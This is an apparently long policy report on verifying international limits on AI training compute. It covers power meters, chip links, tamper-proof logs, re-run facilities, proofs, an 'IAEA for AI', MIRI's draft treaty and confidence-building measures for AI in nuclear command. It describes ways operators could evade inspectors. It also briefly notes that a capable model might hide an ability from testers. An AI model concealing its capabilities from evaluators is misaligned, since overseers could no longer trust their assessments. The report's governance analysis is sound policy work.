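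Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work occupies. Each declared operation costs between r₁ and r₂ in energy, and each hidden one costs at least c. Let b be the hidden work that uncertainty about idle power and other overheads would allow, and γ the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. As a share of the machine's capacity, the hidden work can be no larger than the smaller of

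h(r₂ − r₁)/c + b  and  γ(1 − h)

The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by the time the declared work leaves free. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave r₁ = 1.10, r₂ = 2.19 and c = 0.51 picojoules, which makes b about 0.26. Hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast, so γ = 2. With h = 0.42, both expressions come to about 1.16. An inspector who had only a power meter and knew the declared work's number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chip could have done in that format.

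This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without changing the energy reading. If the inspector also re-ran the declared work, the theoretical limit would drop to 34%, and further assumptions about the hidden work would lower it to 6%. But re-running helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and no deployable method can yet establish that when the operator doesn't cooperate.

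If the result held for H100s, 6% of the peak capacity of a site with 100,000 of them would be about 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, nearly twice the limit in the example. Meters can therefore support an account of computing time but cannot replace it.

### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting how fast groups of chips can communicate with one another. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but it could not easily share the weight changes of a large run with other groups.

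Suppose the outside link carries 20 megabytes per second, enough for 100,000 word fragments with 200 bytes of packaging each. A model with 500 billion weights produces about one terabyte of changes per step, at two bytes per weight. Sending those changes would take 14 hours per step, so transfers for a 10,000-step run would take almost 16 years. A group that worked alone instead of communicating would need 62 years to perform 10^26 operations.

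Scher and Thiergart think states could introduce limits on AI training with minor changes to existing technology and without access to code. Inspectors would still have to visit to check that nobody had added a cable.

But better training methods could let operators get around the limit. An operator who compressed the changes 100-fold and exchanged them only every 100 steps would need 14 hours for all the transfers in the run. The resulting model might be worse, but developers have commercial reasons to improve such methods because they want to train across several sites anyway.

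### Logs that the operator cannot rewrite

Inspectors need a record of what the chips did, but the operator wants to keep that record private. A cryptographic commitment can meet both needs. The operator combines the record with a secret random number and gives inspectors a hash of the result. The random number keeps the contents private, and the hash prevents the operator from later substituting a different record.

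The inspector also has to know that the original record was true. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two ways to generate trustworthy commitments. One uses "confidential computing", a set of security features in some leading chips that keep data private while proving which code is running. The other puts separate devices on the network cables to hash all the traffic.

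*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for the network device. It would sit where a data centre's cables connect to outside networks. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light and contain no processor, would let the host check that the inspector receives the correct hashes and nothing else. The operator might try to smuggle data out in the technical fields that accompany each message, so the device would overwrite those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together.

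Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not prevent the run itself. The operator would also have to store all the underlying data for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

Inspectors could then challenge records at random, using the same sampling rule as for cans of plutonium. If an operator with 100,000 chips hid a run of 10^26 operations among a year's declared work, about 8% of its records, if all were of equal size, would be false. Challenging 37 records would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. For a state with a million chips, they would need 377 challenges. Sampling works far better here than in a nuclear command system, because hiding a large run requires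 many false records.

### Repeating the work in a trusted facility

To test a challenged record, someone has to repeat the computation. Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center", which the parties would build and guard together. Suppose inspectors challenge steps 4,000 to 4,010 of a run. The operator sends the code, the training data and the weights at step 4,000 in encrypted form. Computers in the facility check these against the earlier hash, repeat the ten steps and compare the result with the recorded weights at step 4,010. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

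The facility can be much smaller than the sites it checks. Repeating 1% of a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 chips running for 100 days.

The facility would be an information barrier the size of a building. Both sides would have to authenticate and certify every computer in it, which was already hard to do for a single detector. The facility would also hold rival states' most valuable models in one place, so intelligence services would want to break in.

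Results are hard to match exactly because chips may round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation. The parties would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheating operator might hide something within that tolerance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names another unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

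Non-nuclear-weapon states could do more here than in warhead inspections. Norwegian or Brazilian engineers could help build and run the facility, since Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ordinarily cover model weights.

### Proofs without a trusted facility

In principle, a developer could replace the re-run with a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out each training step correctly. Generating these proofs is still too slow for large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

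Proofs take less computation when they cover less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, but it covers only changes to a small set of added weights, not the whole model. Ten thousand such steps would take two to four days.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. The method does not prove how the model was trained. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking a proof took less than half a second. These times are for the model's main operations, measured separately, not for a complete proof.

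Such a proof would suit a rule about what a model can do, like the limit on offensive cyber capabilities that Baker described in 2023. It wouldn't help check a limit on training compute, because it looks the same however long the developer trained the model. The developer could also commit to a weaker model than the one it uses.

Even a complete proof of training would show only that the declared run took place as described. A treaty limit is mostly about undeclared runs, and inspectors need the chip count and the account of computing time to rule those out.

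Third parties could benefit more from these proofs than from zero-knowledge warhead tests, because anyone, including states that took no part, can check the mathematics afterwards. They would only have to trust that the auditor chose the test texts after the developer had committed to the weights.

### Can inspectors trust the chips?

The main studies agree on most of the chain but differ on how much existing hardware can contribute. Harack and colleagues are the most hopeful. They see potential for a rapid rollout across an important part of the world's AI hardware because some leading chips already have confidential computing. They are more doubtful about adding new monitoring functions to chips, since nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

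MIRI objects that current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key. Baker and colleagues warn of untrusted suppliers and think states may have to replace insecure chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A manufacturer can also hide a flaw that nobody can repair once the chip is in use.

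The doubters have the stronger case where the opponent is a state. Companies developed confidential computing mainly to protect customers' data from whoever runs the computers. Under a treaty, China might have to trust chips designed in the United States, and American inspectors might have to trust chips that had been in Chinese hands for years. A state that holds the chip and has a good laboratory and plenty of time is much harder to defend against than a dishonest cloud company.

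Separate devices avoid part of this problem because the parties can build them together from simpler components. Harack and colleagues estimated that several months of focused effort might be enough to design, build and deploy some of them. Almost a year later, Cankaya and colleagues had a design but no working device, though the estimate assumed focused effort.

The overall forecasts differ less. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious work. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they describe to need years of research. Baker, who compared AI verification with nuclear arms control in 2023, thought that preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that arms control had managed before. He advised states to set up an incomplete system early so that they could close its gaps quickly once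 they had the political will.

Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access. This is technically true, since a guard can confirm that a machine is switched off without using cryptography. But more access brings back the trade-off between transparency and security, because the operator most worried about spies would have to admit the most inspectors.

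Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states to find ways around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, and they also cover sites that inspectors do not know about. But their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

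### What escapes

Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it does not affect smaller users. Harack and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that operators will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss, and conclude that inspectors must cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart also worry about sites with only 5,000 chips. In the six-site example, each site has just under 5,000 chips, or about 1,300 if the run takes a year.

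Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous models come to need less computing power, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other checks. Chip registration would then matter more, because it does not depend on the size of the building. It would still miss chips that disappeared before the register began.

A small hidden site can also be useful to a state without completing a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a state could do forbidden research on secret chips and then use the results to train models on monitored ones. Inspectors would find all the computing time on the monitored chips accounted for, and only a review of the training methods might reveal the forbidden research.

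Work that is mostly inference creates a different kind of loophole. Many models give better answers when they spend more computing on each question, so a state could gain capability without another large training run. Developers also have models generate many answers and then train on the best ones. Most of that work is inference, so power meters would correctly classify it as inference, and interconnect limits would not block the resulting text. A hashed log could record this work, but the treaty would have to specify how much of it counts as training.

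Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover inference and the training that follows a model's main run. MIRI suggests developing chips that can only do inference. Companies such as Groq already sell chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient for a large training run, but a determined state might still use them for one. Even a chip that could not be used for training could generate text for training a model on other chips.

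Military data centres would be the hardest to include. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it. They suggest studying data centres built in containers, which inspectors could examine before the state moved them to an undisclosed place. After that, the inspectors would depend entirely on the seals and monitoring equipment sent with the containers.

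## What an "IAEA for AI" could and could not copy

Researchers have designed chip registers, power meters and re-run facilities for checking AI training, and the usual suggestion is that a new agency modelled on the IAEA would run them. In May 2023 OpenAI described an agency that could vet models against safety standards, restrict how companies deploy them and track the use of computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea a month later but said "only member states can create it", according to TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*.

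Member states have not created an "IAEA for AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for one again at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, according to *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit* (Kalak, 2026). In September 2026 two non-nuclear-weapon states, Norway and Finland, proposed an institution that would set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

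### The supporters' case

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes in detail an agency that would develop safety and security standards for the largest AI models, check that states and companies meet them, and help spread the benefits. He takes this mix of roles from the IAEA's statute, under which the agency promotes nuclear energy and guards against its military use.

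Belfield would build the agency in steps. Several governments already have institutes that test new AI models. These institutes could agree on common tests, which would become international standards. The agency could then compare companies' published safety policies with their conduct, monitor chips remotely and, much later, send inspectors to the largest data centres. He expects this to take years or decades, and notes that governments took more than a decade after the IAEA's founding to agree on its standard inspection agreement.

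Critics objected as soon as the idea of an "IAEA for AI" spread in 2023. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two fields are too different. Belfield answers three common objections. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger from AI as they did on the nuclear danger in 1957. He replies that official tests of new models will supply the evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software. He accepts this for a finished model but not for training, which needs huge amounts of equipment and electricity. The third is that the IAEA has failed. He replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful.

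His argument about hardware is the strongest of these. Each of the nuclear industry's sensitive dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced chip have only one to three. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes the same point in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* by comparing the one TSMC and one ASML with the nine nuclear powers. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy instead calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Both can be right, since new chips come from a few factories but finished models spread by copying.

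Some supporters care more about fairness. British and American institutes test the leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) asks why the UN's other 191 members should go without that assurance. He points out that countries with no nuclear programme benefit from IAEA inspections they could never organise themselves.

### Which tools would carry over

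*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, three of them at length. For each tool, Krawec considers how complex it would be to adapt, whether it would need several governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. She leaves aside whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

The IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database of news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, is the easiest part to copy. Software adds new items twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and ranks them by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. A public version for AI could collect model releases, patents and chip shipments. Researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

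Under the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states report more information than their agreements require, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often than required. AI companies do something similar when they publish "system cards" on a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests they add incidents of misuse and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. This needs no new agency, but it depends on the companies' willingness.

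A Physical Inventory Listing itemises all the nuclear material at a plant. For AI, a data-centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory and network equipment in a confidential report to a central authority. Krawec rates this tool lowest because no authority has the power to demand the list.

| IAEA tool | Krawec's rating for AI | How a dishonest developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
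| Open-source database | High | Publish nothing about the project |
| Voluntary reports | Medium | Leave out whatever is awkward |
| Inventory of equipment | Low | Keep chips off the list and out of the inspectors' sight |

Krawec rates how easy each tool would be to introduce. The easier tools would generally prove less. A company breaking the rules could keep publishing system cards, but it would have trouble passing an inventory if inspectors came to count the chips. The obstacle to the inventory is political, and an agency with legal powers would remove it.

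Krawec stresses that the tools are also more useful together. For example, shipping records might show 5,000 chips going to a company whose inventory lists 3,000. Neither document proves anything alone, but the discrepancy gives inspectors a reason to ask about the other 2,000.

Among the other safeguards methods, inspectors would be able to use seals and cameras on server racks, and accountancy would track chip-hours instead of kilograms of nuclear material. Environmental swabs have no good counterpart, because inspectors can find uranium particles years after the work that left them, but a chip holds no trace of an old training run once the operator has wiped its memory.

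The IAEA's methods are hardest to copy when inspectors need to test what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but have no equivalent measurement for AI capabilities. An inspector with a Geiger counter does not have to be as clever as the people who built the reactor, but one testing a very capable model may have to match the model's abilities, or at least notice when it is hiding one.

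Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so most proposals limit training compute rather than abilities. The agency would then need a compute threshold equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity.

### A significant quantity that shrinks

Eight kilograms of plutonium can serve as a fixed yardstick because the physics of a chain reaction does not change, but the computing needed for a given AI result keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at a factor of three each year, based on past trends.

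Take a training run that needs 29,000 chips for 100 days, as a run of 10^26 operations would. If methods improve by a factor r each year, the same result after t years needs

29,000 ÷ r^t chips

for the same 100 days. The table compares the threefold rate with one twice as high.

| Years from now | Chips needed at a threefold rate | Chips needed at a sixfold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
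| 1 | 9,700 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 5 | 120 | 4 |

At 1.4 kW per chip, the site would shrink from 40 MW to 4.5 MW in two years at the threefold rate, and to about 1 MW at the sixfold rate. It would drop below 10 MW, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, after about 15 months at the lower rate and nine months at the higher one.

These rates are very uncertain. The threefold figure is a historical average, and the sixfold one is an assumption about faster progress. A single invention can also bring faster progress than the average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. If progress instead slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the run would still need about 12,900 chips after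 two years, which would leave the inspectors far more time.

An AI agency's starting threshold would also be uncertain, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The IAEA can argue about whether its 8 kg threshold for plutonium is slightly too high, but an AI agency's threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the agency could not find out until somebody had trained the model.

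An agency could lower its limit every year to keep pace with more efficient training. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to cover the same capability. Each reduction would bring in more companies, universities and data centres, most of them harmless and all with secrets to protect from inspectors. Governments would also have to agree to each change or let officials make it for them.

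### Material that anyone can copy

Controlling chips does little about a model that already exists. A model with 500 billion weights fills about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in a little over two hours. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors could not detect it by checking for missing stock and would have to monitor what leaves the data centre. Brundage imagines them checking that nobody carries weights out on a thumb drive.

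Disarmament is also hard to verify because models can be copied. Unlike a state that hands over its plutonium, a state that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere.

Many developers publish their weights deliberately. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using the ones whose weights are already public. They estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, lets anyone download its models, so public models probably trailed the best ones by roughly six months at the time. The gap differs from task to task and may have changed since.

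If public models follow that closely, an agency that inspected only the leading companies would often be checking abilities that anyone could download six months later. Public models still need chips to run, so controlling chips can limit how many copies an owner runs at once, though it cannot take the model away. It can also limit further training, which Scher and colleagues would cap at 10^23 operations for existing models.

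### What would the bargain be?

The NPT offered non-nuclear-weapon states civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament in return for accepting IAEA inspections. It also fixed the two classes of state by recognizing as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

An AI treaty could hardly copy the 1967 cut-off. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, and a state either had set one off by then or had not. If an AI treaty gave special status to countries where someone had trained a model with 10^26 operations by a certain date, governments that saw the date coming would have a reason to hurry. The distinction would also fade quickly. If the computing needed to match a given model fell threefold each year, a latecomer could match that one two years later with a ninth of the computing.

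An AI agreement would also differ from the NPT in that some non-nuclear states would supply the technology, whereas the NPT's bargain was that they would receive it. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, are both nuclear-weapon states. But of the countries Belfield lists as dominating the chip supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), only the United States has nuclear weapons. The Dutch government could in principle slow down any country's AI industry by refusing to license ASML's machines.

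These suppliers probably wouldn't use that power against Washington. Belfield attributes their support for American export controls to shared concern about China and their alliances with the United States. Taiwan poses a further difficulty because it is not a party to the NPT and few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency.

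Belfield proposes chips as AI's counterpart to civilian nuclear technology. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states whose regulation the agency had found compliant. He thinks this would give members lasting influence because chips go out of date within a few years, so companies that want to stay at the frontier must keep buying new ones.

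That should work on companies that compete to have the best model. It would work less well on a government that wanted one particular dangerous ability, because better training methods let old chips do more each year. The agency also couldn't withhold chips itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that export controls belong to states and to bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, not to the IAEA.

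### The charge of a second two-tier order

Belfield expects critics to call his agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have called the NPT, because it would divide states into those that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large chip importers that might resent it. Accascina thinks a divided order is already forming without any treaty. In the summer of 2026, the US Department of Commerce let about a hundred American institutions use Anthropic's most capable model, two weeks after an export-control suspension took it offline for everyone. The White House made both decisions, and European officials complained about depending on it.

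Belfield replies that export controls already exclude some countries, and that under his agreement they could at least regain access by meeting the standards. The NPT offers no similar route to nuclear-weapon status, which it limits to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Members would also have to follow the agency's standards at home, which is more than the NPT requires of the nuclear-weapon states.

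This is a good argument for preferring the agreement to today's export controls. It answers the charge of inequality less convincingly, because the United States designs most of the chips and nobody could easily withhold them from it if the agency found it in breach. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Such a body might set useful standards, but China would have little reason to accept its findings, whereas the IAEA's findings carry weight partly because rival powers belong to it.

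Other supporters use the complaint about inequality to argue for an agency. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want one so that a few companies or powerful states do not decide AI's direction alone. Norway and Finland's initiative likewise calls on governments to prevent gaps in access to AI's benefits from widening. Whether an agency would meet these hopes depends mainly on who can vote in it and whether it could find that a powerful member had broken its commitments.

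### What happens after inspectors find something

Detecting a violation might change little, even if the agency is fair and well equipped. The IAEA can inspect and report, but it cannot punish anyone. Wasil (2024) describes the case of Iran in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. Whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and sanctions followed. These led to negotiations and the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

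The Iran nuclear deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. The Trump administration said the deal gave Iran too much and required too little inspection, which the deal's advocates denied. Wasil concludes that enforcement depends on the preferences of individual states, above all the great powers, and that these preferences change with their leaders.

Brundage reaches a similar conclusion from the later fighting. He considers access to the relevant sites and a reputation for neutrality the two essentials of an "IAEA for AI", and thinks the IAEA largely had both in Iran. He writes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings, yet "bombs are still falling". The agency then lost much of its access because of the war, so the failure to settle the dispute also led to a failure of detection.

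Brundage thinks the outcome might have been different if the 2015 deal had survived. This seems plausible, and it suggests that inspections work best as part of a political settlement that gives the inspected state a reason to put up with them.

Wasil finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 the OPCW found that Syria had violated the ban on chemical weapons and suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia supported Syria and the Security Council did not agree on stricter measures. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but the organisation did not open an official investigation.

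The veto would matter even more for AI. The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five nuclear-weapon states, and they include both leading AI powers. If an agency reported an illegal American or Chinese training run to the Council, the accused government could block any penalty.

### The last mile, and how long it takes

Inspectors may also miss the most important fact. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. Large-scale enrichment in Iran was fairly easy to verify, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He expects a similar problem with AI. An agency could probably monitor the ten largest data centres, but monitoring the largest hundred would be much harder, and the agency might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up research.

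The time available for a response also matters. In arms control, "breakout time" is the time a state needs to get a weapon once it has decided to build one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country's breakout time at about a year. Brundage warns that some important steps in AI might take only hours, minutes or seconds, but adds that the most dangerous ones may take months.

The time needed for a training run falls between these extremes. If a state with 100,000 declared chips expelled the inspectors and used all the chips for one run, it could complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. That is close to the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a loss of separated plutonium. If training efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could achieve the same result in about three days after two years. By comparison, more than a decade passed between the exposure of Iran's secret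 nuclear programme and the start of the nuclear deal.

Wasil still sees value in an agency. Its inspectors could give governments facts that most of them trust, and without those facts a government might act on suspicion alone. He also doubts that an AI agreement has to be permanent. Holding back the most dangerous work for 10, 30 or 50 years might be enough, while researchers learn how to control advanced systems.

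### A design that departs from the IAEA

Unlike Belfield's agency, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

| | IAEA safeguards | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect the diversion of material while states use nuclear energy | Halt the development of more capable general AI |
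| Who decides | A board of member states | At first the United States and China, each with a veto |
| Whom the limits bind | Mainly non-nuclear-weapon states | Every party, including the two on the council |
| The limit | Fixed amounts of material | Amounts of computing that officials can change |
| Approval in advance | No | Yes, for medium-sized training runs |
| After a violation | A report to the Security Council | Sanctions, then possible action to disrupt the project |

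The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the number in the 29,000-chip example. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded this limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

Within 120 days, each government would have to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a group below the limit could not easily complete a forbidden run. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

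Scher and colleagues deal with the shrinking threshold in two ways. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could immediately lower a limit for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable, because better methods would otherwise undo any limit on computing. If methods kept improving at the threefold rate, a legal training run of 10^24 operations could match DeepSeek-V3 within about a year.

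The research ban follows from the arithmetic, but it may be the hardest part to verify because research can consist of a few people working on an idea, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, and think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a government could misuse the power to track researchers, but argue that a company or government with sole control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near will find this argument much less persuasive.

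The draft would also require developers to reveal more than they would under verification methods that hide the model from inspectors. Before a medium-sized run, the developer would have to show the technical staff all its training code and data, under supervision and with a record of who looked at what. The staff would share information about these runs with Washington and Beijing. Inspectors could not take any data away, but those who read a rival's code would remember some of it.

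Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. For anything smaller, each government would have to search its own territory while foreign inspectors watched, and a government that wanted to hide chips could deliberately do a poor job.

The draft treats states more equally than the NPT in that the strongest AI powers would accept the same limits as everyone else, but less equally in that two nuclear-weapon states would control the agency. In an earlier version, *Article III* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty draft, a conference of all the parties set general policy and elected the executive council. The later version prioritizes speed and the consent of the two strongest powers. A council of two can act quickly when both members agree, but either can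 block a challenge inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence, which the draft expressly allows.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They therefore propose building up to one in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures that governments could take now.

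## Confidence-building measures that need no inspection

Governments can tell one another about AI in their nuclear forces without admitting foreign inspectors to their command centres. Such exchanges can make a state's promises more believable and keep a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they cannot prove that a state keeps humans in control. There is no simple way to verify human control, as Saltini (2025) points out in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief from the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London think tank.

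### How information short of proof can help

A step tells other governments nothing if a state that breaks its commitment would take it just as readily, but violators are more reluctant to take some steps than others. Let h be the chance that a compliant state would take a given step and v the chance that a violator would. For an observer who sees a state take the step,

new odds of compliance = old odds × h/v

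Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks it 70% likely that a state keeps humans in control of launches. If asked, perhaps 98% of governments that keep this commitment would say they do, and so would 95% of those that break it, so the statement raises the observer's estimate only to 71%. If 30% of compliant governments but only 15% of violators would publish a standing order that forbids automated launch, publication raises the estimate from 70% to 82%. Not publishing the order lowers it only to 66%, because most compliant governments wouldn't publish it either.

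Violators are less likely to make a false statement when exposure could harm them. The officers who run the system would know if a published order was false, and one of them might tell a journalist or a legislator. A government caught lying would also find it harder to make other agreements. These risks are smaller where the government controls the press and the legislature, so the same order is weaker evidence when such a government publishes it.

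Confidence-building measures can also help when nobody suspects a lie. Saltini describes how one state's adoption of AI may push others to match it, find ways to disrupt it or change their doctrine. If a government explains early what a new program does, its rivals have less reason to prepare for the worst. Under other measures, a state tells a rival about an event before the rival's sensors detect it, so that officers who see something alarming already know what it probably is. Even enemies can want these warnings, because neither side gains from a war that starts by mistake.

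### The 1988 agreement on missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union adopted a measure of this kind for missile tests. In an agreement their foreign ministers signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, each country promised to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a second notice.

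The sender reveals few secrets under the agreement. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, which hardly helps anyone find the submarine. The sender also decides how large to draw the impact area, and governments normally warn ships and aircraft away from such areas anyway.

The rule also leaves little to interpret, because it applies to every launch of the listed types and nobody has to judge whether a particular test might alarm the other side. Both countries had satellites and radars that could detect launches, so each could check the notices against what it saw and would probably spot an unannounced launch. The messages travel between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987.

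Announcing a missile test would do little to disguise an attack. A notice covers one launch towards one area, and radars would show within minutes if the missile was heading somewhere else. Destroying the other side's forces would take hundreds of missiles, and the notice would account for only one.

The agreement covers only the missiles it lists and only two countries. Advance notice is also useful only if it reaches the people monitoring the radar. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from northern Norway. Norway had notified Russia beforehand, but the message had not reached the crews, and the alarm went as far as President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

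The 1988 agreement on missile launch notices has no end date. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices. India and Pakistan agreed on a similar arrangement in 2005, and Russia and China in 2009. Measures that are easy to carry out and useful to both sides can evidently survive bad relations better than treaties that limit weapons.

If governments agreed to announce new AI models in nuclear command, outsiders would be unlikely to detect a failure to do so. Frequent software updates would also leave no single moment to announce. Notices would work better for activities that other states can observe. SIPRI suggests rules for such activities, modelled on the US-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). Its examples of potentially destabilising activities include a test that Australia, the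 United Kingdom and the United States planned in December 2023, using AI to process sonar data and track Chinese submarines.

### Proposals for AI in nuclear forces

SIPRI offers the widest choice of measures in its October 2025 report on AI and nuclear weapons. Saltini's ELN brief focuses on thresholds for using AI. SIPRI draws on a 2023 study of confidence-building measures by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit that has also worked on crisis communication. The table applies the test from the start of this section to the main types of measure.

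| Measure | What a state discloses | To whom | What the recipient can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Which steps it counts as part of a nuclear decision | The other states in the talks, later the public | What the promise covers |
| List of excluded functions | Where it will not use AI | Everyone | Which uses would break its word, and perhaps which ones it wants to keep open |
| Exchange on testing | Methods, possibly error rates | Selected governments | How carefully the state looks for faults |
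| Report of a failure | What went wrong and how engineers fixed it | An ally, or a rival in private | What to look for in its own systems |
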